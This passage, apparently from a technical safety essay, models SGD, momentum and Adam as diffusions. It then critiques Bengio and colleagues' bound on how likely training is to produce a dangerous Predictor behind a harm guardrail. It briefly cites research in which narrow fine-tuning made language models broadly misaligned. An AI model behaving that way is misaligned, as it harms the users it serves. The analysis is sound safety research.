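In a fuller model of a particle in a fluid, the particle has a velocity $p$ as well as a position. This is underdamped Langevin dynamics:

$$d\theta = p\,dt, \qquad dp = -\nabla J(\theta)\,dt - \gamma p\,dt + \sigma\sqrt{\gamma}\,dW.$$

The loss now pulls on the velocity, friction of strength γ slows it down, and the noise kicks it. Rajpal, Leimkuhler and Jiang (2025), in *Adaptive Stepsizing for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in Bayesian Neural Networks*, give the stationary distribution. In the present notation its density is proportional to

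$$\exp\!\Big[-\frac{2}{\sigma^2}\Big(J(\theta) + \tfrac12\|p\|^2\Big)\Big].$$

The exponent is the sum of a term in θ and a term in $p$, so θ and $p$ are independent at equilibrium, and θ alone follows the same Gibbs distribution as before. This requires the noise to have constant strength and be equal in all directions. Friction affects this distribution through σ², which doubles if the friction is halved and the random force stays the same.

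SGD with momentum coefficient μ is a discrete version of this process, with a time step of $\sqrt\eta$ and velocity $p = -\sqrt\eta\,m$. The friction is then $(1-\mu)/\sqrt\eta$. If the gradient noise has variance $s^2$ in every direction, the random force has variance $\sqrt\eta\,s^2$ per unit of time, and dividing by the friction gives

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{\eta\,s^2}{1-\mu}.$$

Plain SGD has σ² = ηs², so SGD with momentum μ behaves like plain SGD with learning rate η/(1 − μ). With μ = 0.9, that is ten times η. Adding this much momentum without lowering η increases a Gibbs factor from $e^{-1000}$ to $e^{-100}$.

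The theory in *The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD* (Wang, Malladi and colleagues, 2023) also suggests that SGD behaves similarly with and without momentum, over short and long horizons, when the learning rate is small and gradient noise is the main source of instability. In the paper's experiments on ImageNet and on fine-tuning language models, momentum had limited benefits when the best learning rate wasn't very large.

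At larger steps, momentum can bring SGD closer to the diffusion. For a one-dimensional bowl of curvature λ with constant noise, write η′ for η/(1 − μ). The exact long-run variance is

$$V = \frac{\eta' s^2}{\lambda\left(2 - \frac{1-\mu}{1+\mu}\,\eta'\lambda\right)}.$$

At η′λ = 1.9, plain SGD has 20 times the diffusion's variance. SGD with μ = 0.9 and the same effective rate has only about 5% more variance than the diffusion, because momentum spreads each unit of movement over many small steps, which overshoot less.

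Momentum doesn't even out noise that differs between directions, though. If the noise variance is proportional to the curvature, the parameters still have the same variance in every direction, as they do under plain SGD.

Oberman's relaxation proof also needs changes. In the underdamped process, the noise acts only on the velocity, so the chi-squared divergence can momentarily stop decreasing if the mismatch with equilibrium lies entirely in θ. Proofs for such processes therefore give a decay of the form $Ce^{-rt}$ with $C$ above 1. If every run starts with zero velocity, the divergence of the joint distribution of θ and $p$ is infinite at time zero, no matter how widely the developer spreads the starting weights.

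### The full state of an Adam run

Two Adam runs can have identical weights and different values of $m$ and $v$. Suppose the gradient in one coordinate drops to zero. At β₁ = 0.9, a run with $m \approx \sqrt v$ in that coordinate moves about 9η further before stopping, while a run with $m = 0$ doesn't move. If two runs have equal $m$, the one with a $v$ a hundred times larger takes a step a tenth as long. Behavioural tests of the saved weights can't detect either difference, although both affect how the weights change next.

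A guarantee for continued training therefore has to cover θ, $m$ and $v$ together. The general ceiling for Markov chains applies to this larger state at a constant learning rate, but the constant $M$ compares joint distributions of all three. Adam starts with $m$ and $v$ at exactly zero, so $M$ is normally infinite even with random initial weights. Adam's correction for starting the averages at zero also makes the update rule change from step to step early in training. With the default β₂ = 0.999, this correction takes about 6,900 steps to shrink to 0.1% of $v$.

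### Two diffusion models of Adam

To approximate Adam by a diffusion, theorists must choose how β₁ and β₂ change as the learning rate shrinks. If both stay fixed, θ moves less and less over the steps that the running averages cover. The noise averages out, and Adam becomes deterministic descent along the signs of the gradient.

Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, avoid this by assuming that the gradient noise is much larger than the gradient. On a linear loss, for example, each coordinate of the gradient has a constant mean $a$ and noise of standard deviation $s$. If $s$ is much larger than $a$, then $v$ settles near $s^2$, and without momentum each step is about $-\eta g/s$. After $k$ steps, the total movement has mean $-k\eta a/s$ and variance $k\eta^2$. For both to stay fixed as $\eta$ shrinks, $k$ must grow like $1/\eta^2$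 and $s$ like $1/\eta$.

One Adam step therefore covers η² units of time in their diffusion, compared with η for SGD. They also shrink 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂ in proportion to η², so the averages still cover the same amount of time. In the linear example, they show that no such diffusion exists if the gradient dominates the noise.

*Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* drops the assumption that noise dominates. Leaving out the start-up corrections and a small adjustment to $m$, its model is

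$$d\theta = -\frac{m}{\sqrt v+\epsilon}\,dt, \qquad dm = \rho_1(\nabla J - m)\,dt + \sqrt\eta\,\rho_1\Sigma^{1/2}\,dW,$$

$$dv = \rho_2\big((\nabla J)^2 + \operatorname{diag}\Sigma - v\big)\,dt,$$

with β₁ = 1 − ηρ₁ and β₂ = 1 − ηρ₂. The equation for $v$ includes the squared gradient, which Malladi and colleagues omit because noise dominates it.

| | Malladi and colleagues | *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* |
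|---|---|---|
| Time per Adam step | η² | η |
| As η shrinks, 1 − β₂ shrinks like | η² | η |
| As η shrinks, 1 − β₁ shrinks like | η² | A power of η between 0 and 1 |
| Gradient noise | Much larger than the gradient | Any size relative to the gradient |
| Weak error | At most $C\eta^2$ | At most $C\eta$ |

The smaller error in the left column does not by itself show that the model is more accurate, because $C$ can depend on (1 − β₁)/η² and (1 − β₂)/η², which the theorem holds fixed. At η = 0.001 and Adam's default settings, these equal 100,000 and 1,000, while the corresponding constants in the other model, ρ₁ and ρ₂, are 100 and 1.

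Both theorems cover only a finite time interval. For Adam, that interval must begin at a positive time, because the start-up corrections change abruptly at first. *Effective continuous equations for adaptive SGD* (2025) improves the approximation for Adam to second order, again from a positive time. All these errors are additive, so, as with SGD, the approximations can't certify that the probability of U is very small.

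Language-model developers use values of β₂ that fit these limits poorly. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (Orvieto and Gower, 2025) reports that β₁ = 0.9 with β₂ = 0.95 is the common choice. After training more than 1,300 language models, Orvieto and Gower found that setting the two equal is close to optimal, and several recent studies use 0.95 for both. At β₂ = 0.95, $v$ averages over only about 20 squared gradients. With Gaussian noise, it fluctuates by about 23% of its mean, compared with 3% at β₂ = 0.999, but neither diffusion has a noise term in its equation for $v$.

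### Tests of the two models

Malladi and colleagues adapted the SVAG method, which simulates the diffusion with minibatch gradients. They multiply the noise by a factor $l$, divide the learning rate by $l$, and divide 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂ by $l^2$. Each ordinary step then becomes $l^2$ smaller ones, or 64 at their largest setting of $l$ = 8. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 with Adam, the simulation's total noise variance, gradient length and accuracy stayed close to those of the ordinary run. Pretraining runs of the language models RoBERTa and GPT also matched the simulation. The assumption about noise held throughout training for small batches, but only near the end for large ones.

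*Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* simulated its equations directly on four small networks, with CIFAR-10 as the largest task. Its new model followed Adam's loss more closely than Malladi and colleagues' model did. But these Adam runs used the full gradient plus artificial Gaussian noise, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of real minibatch noise.

Two smaller experiments in the same paper matter more for safety. On a two-parameter loss with a saddle point, the diffusion of Malladi and colleagues ended in a different minimum from Adam, while the newer diffusion ended in the same minimum. On the same kind of loss, AdamW reached one minimum with three combinations of β₁ and β₂ and the other minimum with three other combinations. Within each minimum, the final loss didn't depend on β₁ or β₂. If one of the minima were unsafe, the chance of reaching it would depend on β₁ and β₂,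 which don't appear in the Gibbs formula.

### Batch-size scaling rules

A diffusion model also predicts how to change Adam's settings when the batch grows. For SGD, the noise level depends on η/B, so the learning rate should grow in proportion to the batch. For Adam under dominant noise, the calculation above requires η to grow like $1/s$. Since $s$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt B$, the learning rate should grow only like $\sqrt B$. The two groups agree on this but not on the averages. When the batch grows by a factor $r$, they recommend:

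| Setting | Malladi and colleagues | *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* |
|---|---|---|
| η | Multiply by √r | Multiply by √r |
| 1 − β₁ and 1 − β₂ | Multiply by r | Multiply by √r |
| ε | Divide by √r | No rule |
| Weight decay | No rule | Multiply by √r |

The first rule keeps the whole diffusion unchanged, while the second keeps the final loss and the relative speeds of θ, $m$ and $v$ unchanged. The first also reaches its limit at a smaller batch size. For example, a tenfold larger batch would bring β₁ from 0.9 to zero. In their image experiments, Malladi and colleagues started from β₁ = 0.999.

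Their rule worked well over a wide range of batch sizes. On CIFAR-10, accuracy differed by at most 3 percentage points between batches of 256 and 8,192. On ImageNet, it fell by at most 1.5 points as the batch size rose from 256 to 32,768 with the usual ε. Their small- and large-batch language models differed by at most 0.5 in perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token.

*Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* compares the rules on a language model with 160 million parameters when the batch size increases from 256 to 1,024 sequences. The √r rule gave lower perplexity for all nine starting combinations of β₁ and β₂. When both started at 0.975, perplexity was 19.3 with the √r rule and 19.7 with the other rule at the same weight decay. When β₁ started at 0.9 and β₂ at 0.9875, the perplexities were 23.4 and 185, respectively.

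This is evidence about which settings train better, not about which diffusion is more accurate. The large-batch runs took the same number of steps as the small-batch runs and therefore saw four times as many tokens, so the two sets of runs would not be expected to match.

### A stationary distribution for an Adam-like process

A close match over a finite time doesn't show whether Adam has a stationary distribution or what it is. Nyström (2026), in *Fokker-Planck analysis and invariant laws for a continuous-time stochastic model*, proves that a diffusion similar to the two above has exactly one stationary distribution, over θ, $m$ and $v$ jointly, and approaches it exponentially fast. The loss may have many minima, but its gradient must change at a bounded rate and the loss must rise roughly like a bowl far away. The proof also requires either that the learning rate be small enough or that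 $v$ adapt less than four times as fast as $m$. For discrete Adam, the second condition is roughly 1 − β₂ < 4(1 − β₁), which all the common settings satisfy.

This answers one objection to using a stationary bound for Adam but leaves two gaps. Nyström replaces the squared minibatch gradient in $v$ with the squared full gradient plus a constant, and says that the result doesn't identify Adam's stationary distribution at a fixed step size. The theorem also gives no formula for the distribution, so it doesn't show that U has a small probability.

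Convergence can also be slow from distant starting points. For a one-dimensional bowl, Nyström constructs starting states at distance $R$ from which the run is still at a distance of order $R$ after a time proportional to $R$. Langevin dynamics would need a time of order $\log R$ to converge. The steep slope far from the minimum speeds up Langevin dynamics, but Adam's rescaling cancels most of that advantage.

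### Position-dependent rescaling

To see how rescaling changes a stationary distribution, take Langevin dynamics with one parameter and a preconditioner $G(\theta)$ that varies from place to place:

$$d\theta = -G(\theta)J'(\theta)\,dt + \sigma\sqrt{G(\theta)}\,dW.$$

In the one-dimensional density formula from the discussion of unequal noise, $G$ cancels inside the integral but not in front of it, which leaves

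$$\text{density} \;\propto\; \frac{1}{G(\theta)}\,e^{-2J(\theta)/\sigma^2}.$$

Rensmeyer and Niggemann (2024), in *On the Convergence of Locally Adaptive and Scalable Diffusion-Based Sampling Methods*, explain the extra factor in terms of time. If the process moves twice as fast in some region, it spends about half as much time there. Adding $\frac{\sigma^2}{2}G'(\theta)$ to the drift removes the factor and restores the Gibbs distribution. With many parameters and a matrix $G$, the correction to coordinate $i$ is

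$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_j \frac{\partial G_{ij}}{\partial\theta_j}.$$

If $G$ is constant, the correction is zero and the Gibbs distribution survives, even when different coordinates have different step sizes.

An optimizer like Adam takes relatively large steps where gradients are small, and gradients are zero at a minimum. Rensmeyer and Niggemann tried to sample a standard Gaussian with $G = 1/|J'|$ and no correction. The formula predicts a density of $\frac12|\theta|e^{-\theta^2/2}$, which is zero where the Gaussian is highest. Their histogram after ten million steps matched that density.

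In one dimension the error in the tail is modest. The probability of landing more than six standard deviations out rises from about 2 in a billion to 15 in a billion. In high dimension the error can be far larger. For a loss shaped like a round bowl with a billion independent coordinates, each with its own preconditioner of this form, the uncorrected process has twice the average excess loss of the Gibbs distribution. Let U be the set of models whose excess loss is more than 1.5 times the Gibbs average. The Gibbs probability of U is about $e^{-47{,}000{,}000}$, but the process is in U nearly all the time.

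Adam is less extreme than this example because its $v$ contains gradient noise as well as the squared gradient, so $G$ stays finite at a minimum unless the noise vanishes too. But the multiplication across coordinates is still a danger. If the preconditioner were 1% smaller in U than elsewhere in each of a billion independent coordinates, the density in U would rise by a factor of about $e^{10{,}000{,}000}$.

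### How adaptive samplers restore the Gibbs distribution

Researchers who sample from Bayesian posteriors have studied this correction closely because they need the correct stationary distribution. The correction involves derivatives of $G$, which usually depends on the gradient, so computing it requires second derivatives of the loss. Rensmeyer and Niggemann estimate that this roughly doubles the time and memory of each step.

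Several popular samplers leave the correction out. The best known, preconditioned SGLD, calculates $G$ from a running average of squared gradients that gives the newest gradient a small weight, 1 − α. Differentiating this average with respect to the current θ gives a correction 1 − α times its proper size, so the inventors considered it negligible. But as the steps shrink, θ hardly moves in the time the average takes to adapt, so $G$ becomes a function of the current position. Rensmeyer and Niggemann show that the density is then the Gibbs density times $G^{-\alpha}$. Dividing the correction by 1 − α would fix this, but would require the full amount of computation.

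Adam SGLD, another sampler, adds an Adam-style term to the drift and leaves the noise unchanged. The extra pull makes the distribution too narrow, which is the opposite error, so a bound based on the Gibbs distribution would be too pessimistic.

Rajpal and colleagues avoid the second derivatives by giving up separate step sizes for each parameter. Their method, SA-SGLD, uses a single step size that shrinks when recent gradients are large, and weights each sampled model by its step size. This weighting corrects for having fewer samples from regions that the process crosses quickly. They prove that the weighted averages approach those of the Gibbs distribution, with an error proportional to the base step size. On MNIST, the method made almost no difference with a Gaussian prior on the network's weights. With a prior that favours many near-zero weights, accuracy rose from 98.03% to 98.12%.

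The weights correct an average over many models, but a developer usually deploys only the last one. If training stops after a fixed number of steps, the bias remains. The developer could instead stop when the step sizes add up to a fixed total. In the small-step limit, the final model then has the same distribution as under ordinary Langevin dynamics, because a shared step size changes only how fast the process moves along its path. This stopping rule doesn't work for Adam, because its step sizes differ between coordinates.

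### Spread near a minimum under Langevin dynamics, SGD and Adam

Adam differs from these samplers in one important way: it rescales the noise together with the gradient. Its noise variance therefore contains $G^2$, where the samplers have $G$. A simplified version shows the effect. Ignore momentum and ε, assume small steps, and suppose that gradient noise of variance $s^2$ dominates $v$, so that $\sqrt v \approx s$. Then for one parameter

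$$d\theta = -\frac{J'(\theta)}{s(\theta)}\,dt + \sqrt\eta\,dW, \qquad \text{density} \;\propto\; \exp\!\Big(-\frac{2}{\eta}\int^{\theta}\frac{J'(u)}{s(u)}\,du\Big).$$

After Adam's rescaling, the noise has the same strength everywhere, so there is no extra factor in front. But the rescaling also divides each rise in the loss by the original local noise, $s$, so a barrier where $s$ = 10 gives a tenth of the protection of an equally high barrier where $s$ = 1.

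Near a minimum with curvature λ and noise variance cλ, Adam's pull toward the minimum is $-\sqrt{\lambda/c}\;\theta$. The variance of θ is therefore $\frac{\eta}{2}\sqrt{c/\lambda}$, which agrees with the general formula in *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs*. The table compares Adam with Langevin dynamics and SGD. An exponent of $E$ means that the density at an excess loss of Δ is $e^{-E}$ times the density at the minimum. The last two rows use c = 1 and Δ = 0.5, with σ² = 0.1 for Langevin dynamics, η = 0.001 for SGD and η = 0.01 for Adam, chosen to give equal exponents in the steep direction.

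| | Langevin dynamics | SGD | Simplified Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of θ | σ²/(2λ) | ηc/2 | (η/2)√(c/λ) |
| Scales with curvature as | λ⁻¹ | λ⁰ | λ^(−1/2) |
| Exponent for a gap Δ | 2Δ/σ² | 2Δ/(ηcλ) | 2Δ/(η√(cλ)) |
| Exponent at λ = 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Exponent at λ = 0.01 | 10 | 100,000 | 1,000 |

Adam lies between Langevin dynamics and SGD. As with SGD, an energy gap protects less in steep directions than in flat ones, but the difference is smaller. With the Hessian spectrum that Zhu and colleagues measured, basing the bound on the noisiest direction raises the required gap by a factor of at least 45 for SGD and at least 9 for simplified Adam.

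In a bowl whose steep and flat directions line up with the coordinate axes, simplified Adam is exactly Langevin dynamics on a different loss, with noise level η. In each direction where $J$ has curvature λ, the new loss has curvature $\sqrt{\lambda/c}$. All of Oberman's bounds then hold, provided the energy gap is measured in the new loss. The condition number drops from κ to √κ, which shortens the burn-in. For a billion parameters and κ = 10,000, it falls from about 290,000 steps to about 2,900.

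These results depend on several simplifications:

- Noise must dominate the gradient on the whole way to U. In the table's example the two are equal by the time the excess loss reaches 0.5. Including the squared gradient in $v$ raises Adam's exponents there by about a fifth, so the simplified figures err on the cautious side.
- The curvature must line up with the coordinates. If the steep directions are spread evenly over all the parameters, every coordinate has about the same noise, and Adam divides them all by nearly the same number. It then behaves like SGD with a different learning rate, and the variance no longer depends on λ.
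- The simplified process has no momentum. Adam's average multiplies each new gradient by 1 − β₁, so at small steps momentum leaves the variance unchanged. It does affect how well training works. In the experiments of Orvieto and Gower, RMSprop, which is essentially Adam without momentum, reached a perplexity of 27.0, against 21.9 for Adam.

The experimental support for the variance formula is also narrow. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* confirms it on a two-parameter bowl with equal noise in both directions, where Adam's variance scales as λ⁻¹, like that of Langevin dynamics. That experiment doesn't test the λ^(−1/2) law, which requires noise that grows with the curvature.

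### Weight decay and flat directions

AdamW shrinks the weights by a fraction $\eta w$ at every step, without dividing this shrinkage by $\sqrt v$. Near a minimum at θ = 0, the variance becomes

$$\frac{\eta}{2\big(\sqrt{\lambda/c} + w\big)}.$$

Even in a completely flat direction, this variance is at most η/(2w). With a learning rate of η = 0.001 and weight decay of w = 0.1, the standard deviation is at most about 0.07. Without weight decay, the variance in that direction would keep growing.

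Like the weight penalty discussed earlier, this decay shortens the burn-in. In the simplified model with a billion parameters, the burn-in takes at most about 29/w units of time. For w = 0.1 and η = 0.001, that is 290,000 steps, well within OLMo's 1.9 million pretraining steps. But the equilibrium now depends on the size of the weights as well as on the loss, so the energy gap has to include the penalty. A decay of 0.1 is also far too weak to cancel the negative curvature that Meterez and colleagues found, which can reach the thousands at this learning rate after Adam's rescaling.

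SGD can stop near a perfect fit, but Adam's steps needn't become small until $\sqrt v$ is comparable to ε, because $m$ and $\sqrt v$ shrink together. The optimizer can therefore affect which of many equally good models a run ends at. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) studies slow movement near a continuous set of minima and finds that Adam drifts along the set differently from SGD.

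## Whether training favours dangerous models of equal loss

Oberman's barrier argument can't distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one with the same loss. Bengio and colleagues built their bound for this case, comparing each model only with others of similar loss. They don't assume Langevin dynamics or any other particular optimizer. The choice of optimizer affects their bound only through a single number, the enrichment factor.

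### The bound and its proof

The Predictor, an AI system, assigns probabilities to statements. The loss J measures how far those probabilities are from the honest posterior, which follows from a fixed dataset and a prior by Bayes' rule. A guardrail withholds an answer if, by the Predictor's own estimate, releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too much. A Predictor is dangerous, and so belongs to U, if deploying it behind this guardrail still raises the log-odds of the harm by more than a set threshold, compared with a system that never answers. This comparison uses the honest posterior's probabilities, so the definition doesn't cover hazards for which those probabilities are wrong.

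Divide the possible loss values into narrow bands of equal width, and write $B$ for a band (not the batch size, in this section). Let $\nu_0$ be the distribution of Predictors at random initialization and $\nu_t$ the distribution after $t$ training steps. The bound uses two numbers:

- $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band at initialization.
- $C_{\text{bad}}$, the enrichment factor, is a number such that $\nu_t(U \mid B) \le C_{\text{bad}}\,\nu_0(U \mid B)$ for every band and every step.

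The theorem is then

$$\nu_t(U) \;=\; \sum_B \nu_t(B)\,\nu_t(U\mid B) \;\le\; \sum_B \nu_t(B)\, C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}} \;=\; C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

That line is also the whole proof. For example, if one in a trillion Predictors in each band is dangerous at initialization, and training multiplies that fraction by at most a thousand in any band, then at most one run in a billion has a dangerous Predictor at any given step.

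Bengio and colleagues call the theorem algebraic once the enrichment factor is given, and they prove nothing about the size of either number. Formally, they require only that $C_{\text{bad}}$ be finite, which is a very weak condition. In a band where the dangerous fraction is $r$, an enrichment factor of $1/r$ always works because no fraction can exceed 1, but the resulting bound is useless.

The expectation of little enrichment rests on a restriction on training called consequence-invariance. Training must never reward or select a Predictor for what happens when people use it, which rules out reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes. Dangerous Predictors can then become more common within a band only if danger correlates with something that does affect training.

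The theorem also requires that any set of Predictors with zero probability at initialization keep zero probability afterwards. Training that starts from a single checkpoint violates this condition as soon as the parameters move, so the bound can't be applied to fine-tuning alone. It has to cover the complete run from random weights.

Bengio and colleagues offer a weaker result that doesn't need the assumption about enrichment. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the honest posterior, so it becomes safe if the posterior behind its guardrail is safe. This result doesn't cover the intermediate models produced during training.

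### Ten thousand errors

To show why $R_{\text{shell}}$ should be small, Bengio and colleagues imagine the Predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might take 100 wrongly approved replies per user, or 10,000 errors in all. If 1% of the Predictors in a loss band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is $0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$. They stress that the 1% is illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

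The result depends heavily on that assumption. In the last two rows of the table, each Predictor has its own error rate. The rates follow a beta distribution, a standard model for quantities between 0 and 1, and still average 1%.

| The 10,000 errors | Fraction of Predictors that make them all |
|---|---|
| Independent, 1% each | $10^{-20{,}000}$ |
| Independent, 50% each | $10^{-3{,}010}$ |
| Independent, 99% each | $10^{-44}$ |
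| Independent, 99.99% each | 0.37 |
| 1% on average, correlation of 0.01 between any two | $10^{-240}$ |
| 1% on average, correlation of 0.5 between any two | $10^{-6}$ |

If the errors stay independent, training would have to make each one almost certain before danger became likely. Correlation between the errors has a much larger effect. A correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to detect in most experiments, raises the fraction of Predictors that are dangerous from 10^-20,000 to 10^-240. That calculation assumes that error rates vary smoothly across Predictors. If one Predictor in a million had a single flaw that caused all 10,000 errors, the fraction would be at least one in a million, and the flaw would hardly affect the correlation between any two errors.

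A single flaw is plausible because a network computes all its answers with the same parameters. Bengio and colleagues cite 2025 work by Betley and colleagues in which fine-tuning language models on a narrow task made them broadly misaligned, so harmful behaviours can evidently appear together.

Bengio and colleagues require training to give safety-relevant queries a minimum weight, so a Predictor that underestimates harm everywhere would have a high loss. But a Predictor that underestimates harm in only one rare kind of conversation can fall in a very low loss band. If that kind makes up a millionth of the training weight and the Predictor's loss there is 1 nat higher, J rises by only 0.000001 nats.

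### The finer bound

In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues break the probability of danger within a band into four parts:

$$\nu_t(U\mid B) \;\le\; \exp\!\big[K_B(t) + K_B^{\mu} + \log N_H(B) - d_B\Psi_B\big].$$

The last term measures how rare a harmful pattern of errors is among all the ways a Predictor in the band could be wrong. $N_H$ is the number of harmful patterns, and $K_B^\mu$ allows for an initialization that already favours them. $K_B(t)$ is the contribution of training.

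The probability of harm can remain negligible even when many different patterns of errors would cause it. Suppose errors at any 10,000 of 20,000 opportunities would do the same harm. There are about $10^{6{,}018}$ ways to choose those 10,000, so if errors occur independently with probability 1% at each opportunity, the probability of harm is still at most about $10^{-13{,}982}$.

For the sparsity term, they give an example in which a Predictor's deviation from the honest posterior is equally likely to point in any of $d_B$ directions. Only $m_H$ of these directions matter for harm, so on average they contain a share $p = m_H/d_B$ of the squared deviation. The probability that the share reaches some higher value $v$ is at most

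$$\Big(\frac{v}{p}\Big)^{m_H/2}\Big(\frac{1-v}{1-p}\Big)^{(d_B-m_H)/2}.$$

With a billion directions, 10,000 of them harmful, and danger starting at a 1% share, this probability is about $e^{-5{,}000{,}000}$. The paper's formula gives $e^{-30{,}000{,}000}$ because it swaps the two arguments of a relative entropy. A small case confirms the mistake. For $m_H = 2$, $d_B = 100$ and $v = 1/2$, the exact probability is $2^{-49}$, about $2\times10^{-15}$, which exceeds the paper's upper bound of $2\times10^{-28}$.

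The corrected figure is still tiny. A bigger problem is that the loss bands of real networks aren't round. Most directions have almost no curvature, so a band extends very far along them and contains most of its volume there. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the sparsity term can collapse if harmful deviations lie in these flat directions. If the deviations lie in steep directions, dangerous Predictors tend to have higher loss and the estimate is conservative. Chen and colleagues' evidence that adversarial fine-tuning moves along steep directions gives some support to the second possibility.

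### What the optimizer can detect

Let $F$ be the features of a model that affect its training, such as gradient length, curvature and the optimizer's memory. Then $e^{K_B(t)}$ is the largest factor by which knowing $F$ can raise the probability that a model in the band is dangerous. For example, if models with unusually short gradients were a thousand times as likely to be dangerous as the average model in the band, $K_B(t)$ would be at least log 1,000, or about 6.9.

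Bengio and colleagues expect $K_B(t)$ to grow in proportion to the number of errors that harm requires, $m_H$, rather than to the much larger $d_B$. Proportional growth isn't enough in their own chatbot illustration, where the sparsity comes from 10,000 errors with a factor of 100 each. That gives an exponent of about 46,000, or 4.6 times $m_H$, so a $K_B(t)$ of five times $m_H$ would cancel the sparsity completely. For a network with a billion parameters, an enrichment of $e^{46{,}000}$ is a factor of only 1.000046 per parameter.

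The bound is also useful only if $F$ leaves out most of what the optimizer uses. SGD and Adam use the full gradient vector. Two different models almost never have exactly the same gradient, so the full vector identifies the model and therefore whether it is dangerous. With this vector in $F$, $e^{K_B(t)}$ is 1 divided by the initial dangerous fraction, and the bound gives no information. Bengio and colleagues accept that the worst case over features is conservative. The true enrichment is the average factor by which training has multiplied the probability density of each dangerous model in a band.

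The appendix also treats the optimizer state as a function of the Predictor. This is wrong for Adam, because the weights don't determine its running averages.

The appendix suggests a practical test, which is to collect models of matched loss and train a classifier to predict a proxy for danger from their gradients, curvature and optimizer state. If the classifier succeeded, that would be a warning that $K_B(t)$ is large. Its failure would be weaker evidence that $K_B(t)$ is not large, because the proxy has to be common enough to sample, and the dangerous models may be far rarer and have different features.

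### Enrichment under Langevin dynamics, SGD and Adam

For this bound, Langevin dynamics at equilibrium is close to the ideal. Suppose the loss includes a penalty on the weights that matches their initial distribution. The stationary density is then the initial density multiplied by $e^{-2J/\sigma^2}$. In a band of width $b$, that factor varies by at most $e^{2b/\sigma^2}$, so

$$C_{\text{bad}} \le e^{2b/\sigma^2},$$

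which is close to 1 for narrow bands. Langevin dynamics that has reached this equilibrium has almost no preference among models of equal loss, beyond the one already present at initialization.

SGD can strongly favour dangerous models over others of equal loss, because it spends more time where its gradient noise is weak. Take a parameter along which the loss is flat, and suppose that 1% of its range contributes to danger and has a hundredth of the noise variance elsewhere. By the one-parameter density formula for SGD, the parameter spends about half its time in that 1%. If a model is dangerous only when 10,000 such independent parameters are all in their dangerous ranges, the probability of danger rises from $10^{-20{,}000}$ to about $10^{-2{,}989}$.

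The enrichment factor in this example is about $10^{17{,}011}$, even though training receives no information about consequences. Consequence-invariance therefore doesn't make $C_{\text{bad}}$ small. The probability of danger stays negligible only because the example assumes the 10,000 parameters vary independently.

Finite training time causes enrichment too. Formally, consequence-invariance requires each update to treat two Predictors alike if they differ only by a relabelling of equally likely futures. Bengio and colleagues say that a suitably even weighting of training queries would meet this requirement automatically. Such a weighting can make the loss symmetric, but the optimizer's steps also depend on how the network represents each answer.

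Suppose two predictions about equally likely futures have errors $e_1 = \theta_1$ and $e_2 = 10\,\theta_2$, and the loss is $\frac12(e_1^2+e_2^2)$. Swapping the errors leaves the loss unchanged, but the percentage by which each small SGD step shrinks $e_2$ is 100 times the percentage for $e_1$. When $e_2$ has fallen to 1% of its initial size, $e_1$ is still at about 95% of its own. If both errors start with the same Gaussian distribution, the share of models in which $e_1$ accounts for more than 99% of the loss rises from about 6% before training to about 93% at this point. If $e_1$ is an error about harm, SGD has made models with mostly that error more common than models of equal loss with mostly the other.

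Adam changes both parameters at similar speeds, so $e_2$ falls about ten times as fast as $e_1$ in absolute terms. A method that fully corrects for curvature would shrink both errors by the same fraction and so cause no enrichment here. The bias comes from the architecture and the optimizer together, and neither has to refer to harm.

### SGD compared with a Bayesian sampler

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2021) makes nearly the comparison that $C_{\text{bad}}$ requires. It compares how often SGD ends at a particular function with how often one would get the same function by drawing random weights and keeping only networks that fit the training data perfectly. It identifies a function by the labels it gives to a small test set, usually of 100 items.

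The main experiment trained a fully connected network a million times on 10,000 handwritten digits to tell odd from even. Drawing random weights until a network fits the training data is infeasible, so the Bayesian sample was a million functions drawn from a Gaussian process, which approximates the random-weight distribution for very wide networks. About $10^{30}$ functions, meaning labellings of the test set, were possible. Only 913 appeared in both samples, but they made up 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian draws. For the common functions, the two frequencies typically agreed to within a factor of ten.

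The agreement also held approximately for Adam, Adagrad, RMSprop and Adadelta. Adam's distribution was very similar to Adagrad's, and RMSprop's to Adadelta's, but the two pairs differed noticeably. Settings mattered about as much as the choice of algorithm. Adam with a batch size of 32 resembled RMSprop with a batch size of 128, and raising Adam's batch size from 32 to 512 increased its average test error from 1.13% to 2.67%.

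These results also show some enrichment, since functions outside the shared set made up 2.30% of SGD runs and 0.04% of Bayesian draws, a ratio of about 58. The correspondence became much weaker when Mingard and colleagues randomized 20% of the training labels. The shared functions still had 99.3% of the Bayesian probability but only 24.3% of the optimizer's, and the ratio for functions outside the shared set rose to about 108.

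The experiments define these sets after the fact, so the ratios aren't estimates of $C_{\text{bad}}$ for any particular danger. An enrichment of 100 would be harmless if the initial fraction were $10^{-240}$. But the safety bound concerns very rare events, such as SGD reaching a function once in a billion runs, and a million runs provide almost no evidence about those.

The label experiment suggests that the comparison is less reliable when functions take up more similar amounts of parameter space. Mingard and colleagues attribute the close match to huge differences in these volumes. When one function takes up vastly more space than another, almost any local search will find it more often. Random labels reduce those differences, so the details of the optimizer matter more. A hidden behaviour that the training data neither encourage nor discourage may be closer to the random-label case.

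They also found that errors on different test images were roughly independent. Multiplying the error rates for individual images predicted quite accurately how often several errors occurred together. This is the best available support for the independence assumption in the chatbot illustration. But the evidence comes from small networks making ordinary classification errors on at most 100 images, and small correlations that barely change the probability of a handful of errors occurring together can dominate the probability of 10,000 occurring together.

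### Limits on where SGD can go

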